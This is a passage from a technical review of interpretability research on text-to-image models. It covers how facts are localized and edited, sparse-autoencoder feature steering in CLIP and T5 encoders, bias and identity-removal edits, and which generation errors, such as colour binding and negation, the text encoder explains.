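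Later work on text models found that how well tracing predicts the best layers to edit varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies two models that write text by filling in masked words. Tracing results matched the best layers for editing closely in one model (a rank correlation of 0.98) but only loosely in the other (0.33). Tracing results can also depend on wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on which of three phrasings was used.

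In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) show that an edit can seem to confirm a location when it does not. They used probes to pick 16 of a language model's 1,024 attention heads as the likely location of truthfulness. A simple edit to these heads made the model more truthful, and the same kind of edit to random heads had much less effect. But when they optimised the edit for each set of heads, random heads often worked just as well. They also tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and for five of them, editing that head alone worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model.

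CLIP's text encoder shows a similar pattern. Diff-QuickFix, which calculates its edit from a formula, worked only in the first layer. ReFACT, which optimises the new value for its effect on the encoder's final output, worked in all 11 layers that Arad and colleagues tested. On ten edits to roles and appearances, ReFACT succeeded on the edited prompt at least 99.6 per cent of the time in every layer. A combined score for related and unrelated prompts was highest in layer 7 (0.955) and never fell below 0.878. The comparison is inexact because the two methods also change different components, but the results are still good evidence that a fact can be edited at many places in the encoder, including places where tracing found nothing.

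Random locations are therefore a useful control, but the edit needs to be optimised for each one. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026) studies generators that build up a picture from tokens. It compares the 5 per cent of internal positions ranked highest for a concept with a random 5 per cent, and reports that erasing the concept works only at the highest-ranked positions. Wang and Veitch also found that editing random heads failed until they optimised the edit.

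### Images that survive their removal

Generators sometimes reproduce a training picture almost exactly. These pictures offer another way to test where knowledge is stored, because it is easy to check whether one has been removed. *Finding NeMo* (2024) reported that a small number of neurons are responsible and that switching them off stops the reproduction permanently. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace* (2024) went further and proposed that all memorised images depend on one compact part of the network.

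In *Finding DoRI*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches on Stable Diffusion 1.4. After the weights were removed, the original prompts reproduced few or none of the memorised pictures, but slightly different text embeddings still reproduced most of them. The same procedure did not produce copies of pictures that the model had not memorised. The removed weights had connected a prompt to its picture, but other routes to the picture remained. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) makes a similar distinction for erased concepts in general, between methods that guide a generator away from a concept and methods that destroy its ability to draw that concept.

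Kowalczuk and colleagues also found that different removal methods select different weights for the same picture. The 2024 claim of a single compact region was based on one method selecting overlapping weights for different sets of pictures. That overlap may be due to the method as much as to the network. Removal was more robust when the team fine-tuned the whole generator against the embeddings that brought the pictures back, rather than trying to locate the pictures in particular weights.

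## Does changing an encoder feature change the image as expected?

Kowalczuk and colleagues removed weights from the generator and checked which pictures it could still generate. Researchers can also keep the weights unchanged and edit the encoder's vectors while the system runs. If an encoder feature represents laughter, strengthening it should make the person in the picture laugh without changing the rest of the scene. Editing the vectors is the strongest test of a link between an encoder feature and the image. The prompt and the starting noise stay the same, so any difference between the pictures made with and without the edit comes from the edit.

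### Adding a direction to one token

Suppose a researcher adds a direction $d$ of length 1, with strength $s$, to a token's embedding $c$. In a cross-attention layer, an image position with query $q$ matched this token with a score of $q \cdot W_K c$ (before scaling). The score and the token's value become

$$q\cdot W_K(c + sd) = q\cdot W_K c + s\,(q\cdot W_K d), \qquad W_V(c+sd) = W_V c + s\,W_V d$$

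If $W_K d$ and $W_V d$ are both zero, the edit has no effect in this layer, however large $s$ is. Otherwise it changes both how much the position draws on the token and what it gets from it. Let $a$ be the token's attention weight before the edit, $v$ its original value, $\bar v$ the weighted average of the other tokens' values, and $m$ the length of the query. The position's input changes by

$$(a'-a)(v-\bar v) + a'\,s\,W_V d, \qquad a' = \frac{a e^{\delta}}{1-a+a e^{\delta}}, \qquad \delta = \frac{s\,(q\cdot W_K d)}{\sqrt m}$$

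In a small example, each embedding has three numbers, while queries, keys and values are single numbers. With $W_K = (1, 0.5, 0)$ and $W_V = (0, 1, 0)$, the value is the embedding's second number, which stands for redness. The prompt has two tokens, "cube" with embedding $(1,0,1)$ and "table" with $(1,0,0)$. At first, every image position gives each token half its attention weight and receives no redness. We then add $s$ times the direction $(0,1,0)$ to "cube".

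| Strength | Weight on "cube" where $q=1$ | Redness received | Weight on "cube" where $q=-1$ | Redness received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 1.46 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 5.72 | 0.05 | 0.28 |

Tripling the strength from 2 to 6 nearly quadruples the redness at one position but halves it at the other, where "cube" now gets almost no weight. So the effect may not grow in proportion to the strength, and in parts of the picture it can shrink as the strength rises. Adding $(0,0,1)$ instead would change nothing at either position.

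The formula is exact only in the first cross-attention layer, at the first denoising step. That layer changes the image positions, which changes the queries in later layers. Each layer also has its own $W_K$ and $W_V$, so a direction that has no effect in one layer may have an effect in another. If the researcher edits a middle layer of the encoder, the remaining encoder layers also transform the edit, and in CLIP they can spread it to later tokens. In joint-attention models such as FLUX.1, the edit can also spread to other words inside the generator.

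Classifier-free guidance amplifies the edit. If steering shifts the prediction for the prompt by $\Delta$, a guidance scale of 7.5 makes the shift $7.5\Delta$. Some researchers also steer the blank prompt in the opposite direction. If that shifts its prediction by $-\Delta$, the total shift is $7.5\Delta + (1-7.5)(-\Delta) = 14\Delta$. The same reported steering strength may therefore produce very different edits in different studies.

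### Early tests with CLIP

In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) tried to separate written words from the rest of CLIP's embedding. They trained one projection to keep information about spelling and another to discard it, using photographs with and without words written on them. Half the training examples used nonsense strings, so the projections could not rely on the words' meanings. The spelling projection worked best with 64 dimensions, compared with 512 in the original embedding.

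Materzyńska and colleagues tested the effect on images with VQGAN+CLIP, an older method in which the generator does not receive CLIP's vectors. The method starts with a random image code and adjusts it to make CLIP's embedding of the picture as similar as possible to its embedding of the prompt. They applied their projection $W$ to both embeddings, so the method maximised the cosine between $W z_{\text{image}}$ and $W z_{\text{text}}$.

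Text-recognition software searched for words in pictures generated from 1,000 real words and 1,000 nonsense strings. The detection rate with the spelling projection was 25.43 percentage points higher than with ordinary CLIP and 54.92 points higher than with the projection that discards spelling. The criterion was lenient, since a detected word only had to cover a tenth of the picture and share two letters with the prompt.

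In one control experiment, without a penalty to keep the projection close to orthogonal, the spelling-free pictures contained almost no text, but they all showed the same red pattern. Text detection alone is therefore not enough to judge success. The main result is good evidence that part of CLIP's space represents written words and affects images optimised to score well under CLIP. It does not establish that a generator trained on CLIP's vectors would use that part.

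Daujotas's *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* (2024) tested a generator of that kind, a Kandinsky model. The SAE was trained on 1.4 million image embeddings, and about 58,000 of its 163,000 features were ever active. These included features for golden retrievers, image borders and pairs of things. Daujotas also devised a way to preview the effect of steering each feature, and reports that for many features this effect matched what activates them. This is the right comparison, but "many" doesn't specify how often the two disagree.

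### How often do interpretable features steer the image?

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025) measured this by giving each feature two scores. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features on the activations of CLIP's image encoder for ImageNet pictures. They then steered LLaVA, which answers questions about images, and an unCLIP version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, both of which use such activations.

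The interpretability score comes from CLIP-Dissect. CLIP first rates how well each of 1,197 concept words fits each picture in a large collection. CLIP-Dissect then labels a feature with the word whose ratings best match the feature's activations across the same pictures, and the score measures how closely they match.

For the steerability score, the researchers set one feature to a strength of 50. They gave LLaVA a blank white image, asked it to describe the image in one word, and compared the answer with the feature's label. With unCLIP, they used DINOv2 embeddings to compare the generated picture with the 16 pictures that activate the feature most. They avoided CLIP because steering sometimes produced partly or completely noisy pictures, which CLIP cannot score properly.

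The table divides the features at the average of each score and gives each group's share in per cent.

| Features | LLaVA | unCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| interpretable and steerable | 18.84 | 11.88 |
| interpretable only | 19.87 | 14.53 |
| steerable only | 25.03 | 42.76 |
| neither | 36.26 | 30.84 |

In unCLIP, 45 per cent of the interpretable features were steerable, compared with 58 per cent of the others, so features with a clear label were slightly less likely to steer the image well. In LLaVA, interpretable features were steerable more often than the others, at 49 per cent compared with 41 per cent.

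These shares depend heavily on the threshold. When Kulkarni and colleagues used the steerability of CLIP's ordinary neurons as the threshold instead of the average, the share of LLaVA features that passed both tests rose from 18.84 to 29.14 per cent. They give no such baseline for unCLIP. Some of the "steerable only" features may also be coherent, for example a visual texture that none of the 1,197 words describes. Such a feature would still count as steerable under the unCLIP score, which compares pictures with pictures and does not use the label.

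The paper also shows individual pictures from steered unCLIP features and labels them as successes, partial successes or failures. These are selected examples without totals, so they don't provide a success rate, but the researchers say that SAE features often produced noisy images. They set one feature to 50 and all the others either to zero or to their values for a white image, so the generator received a vector unlike that of any ordinary photograph. A feature that fails this test might still work as a small edit to a normal picture.

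To improve the SAE, Kulkarni and colleagues deleted the features with the lowest combined scores, kept about 30,000, and added new units trained to represent named concepts. Average steerability rose by 27.5 per cent in LLaVA (with CLIP as its image encoder) but by only 2.1 per cent in unCLIP. Much of the gain in LLaVA came from selection, because the researchers had chosen which features to keep partly by their steerability. On one version of the test, the kept features averaged 0.263, the new units 0.231 and the original SAE 0.198. However, the new units do fill gaps in the original SAE, which had features for 96.3 per cent of the 1,197 concept words but for only 28 per cent of a list of 20,000 common English words.

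Across 1,329 concepts that had a unit in both LLaVA and unCLIP, the correlation between steerability in the two systems was 0.06. The systems use different versions and layers of CLIP, which could explain some of the disagreement, but the result still suggests that steerability depends strongly on the network that receives the vector. Joseph and colleagues found that 10 to 15 per cent of features were steerable inside CLIP alone, so this figure may be a poor guide to steerability in image generation.

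### Features that respond mainly to images or to text

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, sorted CLIP's features by whether images or captions activate them more. For feature $k$, they averaged the image's share of the activation over $n$ matching pairs:

$$R(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{z^{\text{image}}_{ik}}{z^{\text{image}}_{ik}+z^{\text{text}}_{ik}}$$

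Features more than one standard deviation above the mean count as image-dominant, those more than one below it as text-dominant, and the rest as cross-modal.

They then gave Stable Diffusion 2 the prompt "Please draw an animal" and blended one group of features at a time with those of a photograph of a horse. Blending the text-dominant features changed the kind of animal, for example to an elephant or a horse, without distorting it. Blending either of the other groups broke up the animal's shape and blurred its outline. The researchers conclude that image-dominant features preserve structure and fine detail.

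A simpler explanation is that inserting the photograph's values could distort the picture whatever the features represent. Stable Diffusion 2 learned from text vectors, and image-dominant features are by definition those that tend to be higher for images, so the photograph's values push them above what the generator normally receives. The cross-modal group is the largest, so blending it changes the most numbers. Blending random groups of features of the same sizes would help to separate these explanations. The experiment also used only one prompt and one photograph, and the researchers judged the results by eye.

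### Steering Stable Diffusion's text encoder

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained an SAE on the second-to-last layer of Stable Diffusion's text encoder, using token vectors from a large set of prompts. They kept the features that were active on nouns, adjectives and adverbs in MS-COCO captions, about 10 per cent of the total. To label a feature, they generated four pictures with and without steering and had a vision-language model name the differences, which gave labels such as "elderly", "neon" and "desert". They also steered the blank prompt away from the feature, which makes the edit stronger.

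The labels describe what steering a feature does to the image, which may not match the words that activate the feature. The evaluation therefore tests whether a feature's effect carries over to new prompts, not whether the effect could have been predicted from the encoder.

The researchers measured the effect on 100 pairs of prompts and attributes with CLIP's similarity between picture and text.

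| Picture | Text | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| original | prompt | 0.264 |
| steered | prompt | 0.216 |
| steered | prompt plus the feature's label | 0.228 |

Steering lowered the pictures' similarity to their prompts by 0.048. Adding the label to the prompts then raised it by 0.012, a statistically significant gain but a quarter of the loss. The table doesn't give the original pictures' similarity to the prompts with the label added, so we can't rule out that a word like "neon" would raise the score for almost any picture in this style.

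CLIP may also give a high score for "elderly" to a picture that has the word written on it but doesn't show an old person, as the typographic attacks demonstrate. Other scoring models trained on images and captions may share this weakness, including SigLIP 2, which *D-Scope* (2026) uses to score edits to features inside the generator.

Olson and colleagues found Stable Diffusion 3.5 much harder to steer, which they attribute to its three text encoders. Many of the features their SAE learned there had no clear meaning.

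### Reducing gender bias

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, used steering to make pictures of professions more balanced by gender. They trained SAEs on the second-to-last layer of CLIP text encoders, using 257,478 short biographies of people in 28 occupations. For each occupation, they subtracted the average SAE code of the women's biographies from that of the men's. When generating an image of someone in that occupation, they subtracted a small multiple of this difference from the job word's vector.

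The test used ten pictures for each of 83 professions, generated from prompts that did not specify a gender. A vision-language model classified the people in them as male or female. Skew is the percentage of a profession's pictures that show its more common gender, averaged over professions. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the edit reduced skew only from 85.18 to 83.49. With ten pictures per profession, a generator that produced each gender with equal probability would score about 62, so the edit removed about 7 per cent of the excess over that level.

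The method may be weak partly because the researchers trained the SAE on vectors at the end marker, where CLIP gathers information about the whole prompt, but applied the edit at the job word. Another possible problem is that the formula, taken literally, moves every profession towards the female average, which would not help with professions that the system already draws mostly as women.

In SDXL the skew fell by more than 6 points, but the Inception Score, a measure of image quality and variety, dropped from 13.79 to 10.25. CLIP's score for how well the images match the prompt did not reflect this drop, rising slightly from 21.03 to 21.15. The paper concludes that the method does not significantly affect image quality, which is reasonable for the three older models it tested but hard to accept for SDXL.

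A method without an SAE reduced the skew in Stable Diffusion 2.1 much more than Wu and colleagues' method did, to 76.57 compared with 82.53. However, when a prompt specified a gender, the method without an SAE generated the wrong one 11.39 per cent of the time, compared with 0.60 per cent for Wu and colleagues' method.

### Editing one word's vector in T5

Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *SAEdit*, steer the vector of a single word, which can make only the woman laugh in a picture of a woman and a child. They trained their SAE on the final output of T5-XXL, which the generator receives directly, using 12 million prompts, 10 million of them captions about people. The SAE has 65,536 features, of which about 300 are active for each token.

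One method finds a direction for laughing by comparing prompts such as "a woman" and "a woman laughing". It takes each feature's highest activation over all the tokens in each prompt, then keeps the features whose activation increases by the largest ratio from the first prompt to the second. It repeats this for 100 pairs of prompts and extracts the main direction the results share. To edit an image, it adds this direction to the sparse autoencoder (SAE) code of the chosen word, decodes the result, and generates the image from the original noise. The edit is weak in the first denoising steps and gets stronger later, which preserves the layout.

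The SAEdit study tested 432 edits of pictures of people at several strengths. SAEdit did better than the competing methods on a combination of two measures: how much the picture changed overall, and how much better it matched the requested attribute according to a vision-language model. In a user study with 390 comparisons, people preferred SAEdit overall 70 to 93 per cent of the time, depending on the competitor. One competitor was an image editor given instructions such as "make the person smile slightly" and "make the person smile broadly". SAEdit won 70 per cent of those comparisons, so steering can offer something for gradual changes that rewording an instruction does not. However, the user study covered only 20 edits.

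The same directions also worked in example pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses the same T5 encoder. This suggests that the directions belong to the encoder and that both generators respond to them similarly. There is less evidence that the SAE is necessary, because the paper compares the SAE's directions with ones taken directly from T5's vectors in only a few pictures.

An edit can change more than intended. Adding a beard to a woman turned her into a man, and making a dog green made it look like a cartoon. Kamenetsky and colleagues suspect that the generator's own associations cause these changes. Another possible cause is that the edited vector is unusual. Kaplan and colleagues found that in "a green dog", FLUX.1's vector for "dog" shows no sign of green, so a "dog" vector with greenness added may be unlike anything the generator received in training.

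*Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) also steers Stable Diffusion 3.5 through T5, after training on about 1,500 prompts with known combinations of concepts. The researchers inspected more than 50 edits of hair colour, and the colour was correct every time. If those pictures were a random sample, the true success rate would probably be above 94 per cent. This is strong evidence of control over one attribute, but it doesn't show how much else in the pictures changed. Together with SAEdit, this result suggests Stable Diffusion 3.5 is not inherently hard to steer. Olson and colleagues may have had trouble because they trained one SAE on the output of all three encoders.

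### Removing one person and sparing similar ones

Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, tried to stop Stable Diffusion 1.4 from drawing particular celebrities without affecting similar people. They trained an SAE on layer 9 of its CLIP text encoder, using 4,000 prompts about 100 celebrities. Let $z$ be a token's SAE code, $\mu$ the average code at that position in prompts that do not name the target, and $\hat d$ the direction from $\mu$ to the average for prompts that do. The edited code is

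$$z' = z - s\,\alpha\,\hat d, \qquad \alpha = \max\big((z-\mu)\cdot\hat d,\; 0\big), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

At $s=1$, the component along $\hat d$ falls to its level in other prompts, but not below it. Tokens that show no sign of the target do not change. This avoids one danger of strong steering, which is that subtracting a fixed amount can push the vector far outside its normal range.

For eight targets, the researchers used ArcFace, a face-recognition network, to compare faces from the edited and unedited systems. The average similarity was 0.160 for the targets and 0.760 for similar people, such as Joe Biden when the target was Barack Obama. These averages leave out pictures in which the software found no face, about 10 of 48 for the targets and 2 of 58 for the others. Some of those pictures may be ruined portraits. For some targets, the unedited system did not draw a consistent likeness,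 so the edit had less to remove. General image quality barely changed, with FID rising from 15.71 to 16.11 on 10,000 ordinary captions.

The direction seems to represent more than Elon Musk's name, since the phrase "CEO of Tesla" produced 63 per cent of the signal that his name did, while Bill Gates's name produced little. But no single feature represents Musk. With the paper's default settings, editing 30 features had almost no effect on the combined score for removal and preservation (0.001), while editing 48 raised it to 0.375. The score also depended on the layer, and was highest at layer 9, compared with 0.167 at layer 4 and 0.288 at layer 11.

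The SAE helped preserve other people's likenesses but did not help remove the target. Applying the same formula directly to the encoder's vectors, without the SAE, made removal slightly more effective (0.399 compared with 0.387) but preserved less of similar people's likenesses (a face similarity of 0.722 compared with 0.848).

How the methods compare depends on which model measures the change. Shivam and colleagues score each method by subtracting the change in other pictures from the change in the target's, once using CLIP embeddings and once using ArcFace. With CLIP, their method scored 0.296 and Concept Steerers, an earlier method that subtracts a fixed SAE direction from the text encoder, scored 0.279. With ArcFace, their method scored 0.636 and Concept Steerers scored −0.077, so Concept Steerers changed other people's faces more than the target's. Unified Concept Editing, which edits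 the generator's weights, scored 0.198 with CLIP but came second with ArcFace, at 0.543.

CLIP's embedding of a portrait also reflects the background, clothes and pose, so it is a poor measure of whether the face has changed. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Concept Steerers because the researchers used the steering strength that gave it the best CLIP-based score. A different strength might have preserved more faces.

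## Which errors in generated images does the encoder explain?

When an unedited system gives a cube the wrong colour or draws an object that the prompt rules out, the encoder may have lost the information needed to get the picture right. If that information is present in the encoder's output, studying the encoder's features will not reveal the cause of the error.

### The information bound

Let $B$ stand for whatever the picture has to get right, such as which of two cubes is red. The encoder turns the prompt into the embedding $C$, and the generator computes the image $X$ from $C$ and random noise that has nothing to do with the prompt. If the prompt reaches the generator only through $C$, the inequality that applied to people's ratings of nouns applies here too:

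$$I(B;X) \le I(B;C)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The image cannot contain more information about the prompt than the embedding does.

If users send two prompts equally often, and an ideal reader of the embedding could name the right one with probability $q$, the bound implies that at most a share $q$ of the images can be correct. A picture of a red cube on a blue cube is correct for only one of the two prompts, so anyone who sees a correct picture can name its prompt, and nobody can name the prompt more often from the image than from the embedding. If both prompts had the same embedding, $q$ would be one half, and at most half the images would be correct.

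The bound rarely settles a case, because $q$ is usually close to 1. CLIP's text encoder and T5 compute thousands of numbers from a prompt without any randomness, and two different prompts almost never get exactly the same numbers. Information is sometimes lost, for example when a system cuts off a prompt that is longer than the 77 positions in CLIP's text encoder. More often, the vectors contain the information, but the generator has not learned to use it. In *GRAN-TED*, Li and colleagues warn that a diffusion model does not automatically understand what a language model's vectors encode.

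Many systems also have a second path for the text. Stable Diffusion 3 has three encoders, and DALL-E 2's decoder receives the caption along with the image embedding. Information lost in one encoder then limits the picture only if the other path loses it too. To find the cause of an error, researchers therefore need probes, or experiments that change only one part of the system.

### Swapped colours and garbled signs in DALL-E 2

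The bound matters more for DALL-E 2's image embedding, because the prior samples it at random and can produce similar embeddings for two different captions. Ramesh and colleagues compared DALL-E 2's design, unCLIP, with GLIDE on the prompt "a red cube on top of a blue cube", and unCLIP had more trouble giving each cube the right colour. They suggest this is because the CLIP embedding does not explicitly attach attributes to objects.

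Reconstructions give better evidence than this one prompt. The researchers encoded pictures with CLIP's image encoder and decoded the embeddings. In two examples the decoder mixed up the colours of two objects, and in a third it did not reliably reproduce the relative size of the objects. This process did not use the prior, so the errors came from the embedding or from how the decoder used it, but the examples don't show which.

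The comparison with GLIDE makes it unlikely that lost information alone caused the errors. unCLIP's decoder kept GLIDE's text path, so it received the caption in the same way as GLIDE, where this had worked better. Training may explain why unCLIP's decoder made little use of the caption. Ramesh and colleagues removed the caption from half of the training examples but the CLIP embedding from only a tenth, so the decoder was trained with the embedding more often and may have learned to rely on it.

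The two systems were closer on ordinary captions. People judged that unCLIP's picture matched the caption better than GLIDE's in 45.3 per cent of comparisons (±3 points), and found unCLIP's pictures more varied in 70.5 per cent.

unCLIP was also poor at spelling. For "A sign that says deep learning", it drew signs with garbled text. Ramesh and colleagues offer two explanations. CLIP's image embedding may not record the exact spelling of words in a picture. The tokenizer also hides spelling, since a word arrives as one or more token numbers and not as letters, so the model has to see each token written out in training pictures before it can draw it.

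They tested neither explanation. Materzyńska and colleagues found a 64-dimensional part of another CLIP model's embedding space that represents spelling, so CLIP embeddings can contain at least some spelling information. The tokenizer cannot be the whole cause either, because T5 also works with tokens, and FLUX.1 wrote the requested words far more often with the largest T5 encoder than with the smallest.

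### Does CLIP treat a caption as a bag of words?

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tests whether CLIP treats a caption as a bag of words, meaning a list of words without their order. Its benchmark has more than 50,000 cases. In one part, the model has to choose which of two captions with the same words matches an image, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" or "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP chose correctly in 62 per cent of these cases, against 50 per cent for guessing. BLIP, another vision-language model, reached 88 per cent, so the images did contain enough information to choose correctly. CLIP did no better on relations, with 56 per cent for spatial ones and 61 per cent for verbs, as in "the horse is eating the grass".

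Yuksekgonul and colleagues also showed why training lets models ignore word order. They shuffled the words in the captions of two standard datasets, and most models still matched captions to pictures almost as well as before. CLIP's training loss rewards this kind of matching, so CLIP can do well without using word order. They conjecture that this is why image generators with CLIP encoders draw relations badly, and that Imagen does better because it uses T5 as its encoder.

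Their benchmark scores only the dot product between an image embedding and a caption embedding. A dot product can give the wrong answer even when the embedding contains the right one, as with the apple that CLIP labelled an iPod. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh therefore examined each embedding separately in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025). They used computer-generated scenes, most with two objects, and trained a linear probe for each kind of object to predict its colour or other attribute. No combination of object and attribute in the test set appeared in training.

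On scenes of simple coloured shapes, CLIP matched pictures to the right caption only 58 per cent of the time. Probes were right 96 per cent of the time on its image embeddings and 100 per cent on its text embeddings. With more objects, the probes' accuracy stayed above 80 per cent on text but fell to about 60 per cent on images. In another test, a linear classifier had to detect one red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, which it could not do from a list of colours and shapes alone. It was right more than 80 per cent of the time with up to 35 objects.

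The result for text is less impressive than it looks. As a check, Koishigarina and colleagues trained new encoders only to recognise which attributes were present. Knowing the two colours but not which object had which would give about 50 per cent accuracy, but probes on these encoders reached 66 per cent for images and 85 per cent for text. Text networks evidently preserve much of the word order even when training doesn't require it, so part of the 100 per cent is weak evidence about CLIP in particular. The image result is stronger evidence because a picture has no word order.

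Both embeddings thus encode which colour goes with which object, but in different forms. The probe weights for images and for text had a cosine similarity of only 0.20. When the researchers multiplied the text embedding by one learned matrix, matching accuracy rose from 58 to 95 per cent. The gain was much smaller on real photographs, where accuracy on the attribute cases of Yuksekgonul and colleagues rose from 63 to 69 per cent. Retraining both of CLIP's encoders raised it only to 71 per cent.

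These findings also suggest a different explanation for DALL-E 2's swapped colours. If its CLIP model is like this one, the image embeddings contained the pairing of colours with objects, and the decoder did not use it properly. The low similarity between image and text probes also makes it less likely that a direction found in CLIP's image encoder will appear in its text encoder.

### Repairing the vectors that Stable Diffusion receives

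Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder's token vectors, so results about the pooled embedding do not settle which of its errors come from the encoder. *Training-Free Structured Diffusion Guidance for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022) gives one example of an error from the encoder and one from the generator. To show the encoder error, the researchers encoded "a green bag and a red apple" and used its vectors for the words "a red apple" in place of the usual ones. With the same starting noise, the apple now had a solid green area, because the vectors for "red apple" had picked up green from earlier in the prompt. In the generator error, image positions at a bear's mouth attended to the word "bird", and the bear got something like a beak.

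In *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings*, Zarei, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) measured how often the encoder mixes words up. They used 1,362 prompts of the form "a green bench and a red car" and counted the layers in which a noun received more from the other noun's adjective than from its own. This happened more often in CLIP than in T5, even though T5 had twice as many chances, because in CLIP the first noun cannot receive anything from the later adjective.

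The next experiment tested whether better prompt embeddings would fix the pictures. It kept Stable Diffusion 1.4's U-Net frozen and adjusted each prompt's embedding to fit a set of correct pictures. A vision-language model then scored how well new pictures matched the prompt. The score rose from 0.36 to 0.75 for colours, from 0.43 to 0.73 for textures and from 0.36 to 0.59 for shapes.

The U-Net can therefore draw these scenes correctly when it gets suitable vectors. But this does not show that CLIP had lost the pairing, because the optimised vectors come from finished pictures and may contain much more than the prompt does, including corrections for the U-Net's own weaknesses.

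In a second, more informative experiment, Zarei and colleagues trained a single linear map that computes each token's new vector from the old vectors of that token and its neighbours. The map is the same for every prompt, so it cannot add information about a particular one. It still improved the scores of Stable Diffusion 1.4 by about 16 per cent for colours, 15 for textures and 10 for shapes. At least this part of the error therefore arose because the original vectors contained the information in a form the U-Net could not use. The map also helped PixArt-α, which uses T5, so CLIP is not the only encoder with the problem. Applying the map only in the first fifth of the noise schedule gave most of the benefit.

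Better vectors from the encoder do not always help much. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) tests an encoder that represents each concept separately and finds only marginally better results on new combinations. It concludes that the diffusion model has trouble recombining concepts. An encoder can also cause errors by adding something, as when the word "the" made a small T5-based generator misplace its shapes.

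### Predicting an error without being able to fix it

A measurement on the encoder can predict errors and still give no guidance on how to repair them. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Where to Look Is Not How to Fix*, used 216 pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute, such as "a studio photo of a red pizza" and the same photo of a blue pizza. They trained a simple model to predict the vector $h(p)$ of a full prompt from the separate vectors of the attribute, the object and the context. The error of this prediction, $\hat h$, gives a residual:

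$$R(p) = \frac{\lVert h(p) - \hat h(p_{\text{attribute}}, p_{\text{object}}, p_{\text{context}})\rVert}{\lVert h(p)\rVert}$$

A large residual means that the prompt's vector is not a simple combination of its parts. An index based mainly on this residual perfectly separated the common combinations from the rare ones. It also predicted which pictures would have the wrong attribute, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.89, meaning that a randomly chosen failure had an 89% chance of having a higher index than a randomly chosen success. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

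Rare combinations fail more often, but rarity alone does not seem to explain the prediction, because the index also correlated with the failure rate among the rare prompts alone, at 0.68. Something about how the encoder represents "blue pizza" therefore seems to be associated with failure.

Wu and Summa tried to correct these errors by training small adapters to shrink the residual. The adapters made the vectors of rare prompts more like those of common ones, but on six test prompts a smaller share of the object had the requested colour. Editing the generator's cross-attention raised this share, though only by 2.7 percentage points. Six prompts are too few to say which kind of repair is better in general, but they do show that shrinking the residual doesn't necessarily correct the image. This may be because the adapters were trained to reduce a number computed from the encoder, whereas the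 successful map from Zarei and colleagues was trained for its effect on the image.

### Encoders trained on negation

Stable Diffusion often draws a hat for "a man not wearing a hat". In *Know "No" Better*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trace this to the captions used to train CLIP models. Only 0.7 per cent of captions in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, contain a negation, and many of those negations have nothing to do with what the picture shows. For example, the caption for a picture of ribs says "You will NOT fail with this technique." When CLIP had to match portraits to descriptions such as "a person wearing glasses" or "a person not wearing glasses", it chose correctly 60.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

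The team used language models to help write about 229,000 new captions, many of which name something absent from the picture that one might expect to see there. They fine-tuned only CLIP's text encoder on these captions and called the result NegationCLIP. They then put it into two image generators without retraining anything else, so the experiment directly tests the encoder's contribution. The generators drew images for 107 prompts with negations, using five seeds for each prompt. A vision-language model counted an image as correct if it showed the subject and left out what the prompt negated. The last column of the table gives a separate score for how well images match ordinary prompts.

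| Generator | Text encoder | Negation correct (%) | Ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | original CLIP | 29.5 | 0.786 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CoN-CLIP | 24.3 | 0.783 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | NegationCLIP | 44.9 | 0.790 |
| SDXL | original CLIP encoders | 30.8 | 0.849 |
| SDXL | NegationCLIP encoders | 42.1 | 0.802 |

Changing the encoder fixed some errors, but more than half of the pictures were still wrong. According to the paper's text, both generators gained over 15 points, but SDXL gained 11 and also got worse at ordinary prompts. Park and colleagues think that replacing both of SDXL's encoders at once may have made them less compatible with the generator. CoN-CLIP, an earlier model that other researchers had also trained on negation, made the pictures worse, so it matters how the training represents an absence. *TNG-CLIP* (2025) describes another negation-trained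 CLIP and a benchmark for negation in generated images.

It is tempting to conclude that the original CLIP had lost the word "not". The next study suggests otherwise.

### Drawing what the prompt only mentions

Negation is one of several ways a prompt can mention a thing without asking for it. In *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call the resulting error over-realization. They wrote 698 prompts, each with a target that should stay out of the scene or appear only in a certain way.

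| Family | Prompts | Example | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 200 | a cat on a couch and a dog on the floor, with no book in sight | book |
| Mental state | 75 | a woman at a train station imagines a dead friend arriving | friend |
| Figurative | 237 | "The coach is as fierce as a tiger." | tiger |
| Hidden viewpoint | 186 | a closed desk drawer with a green toy frog inside | frog |

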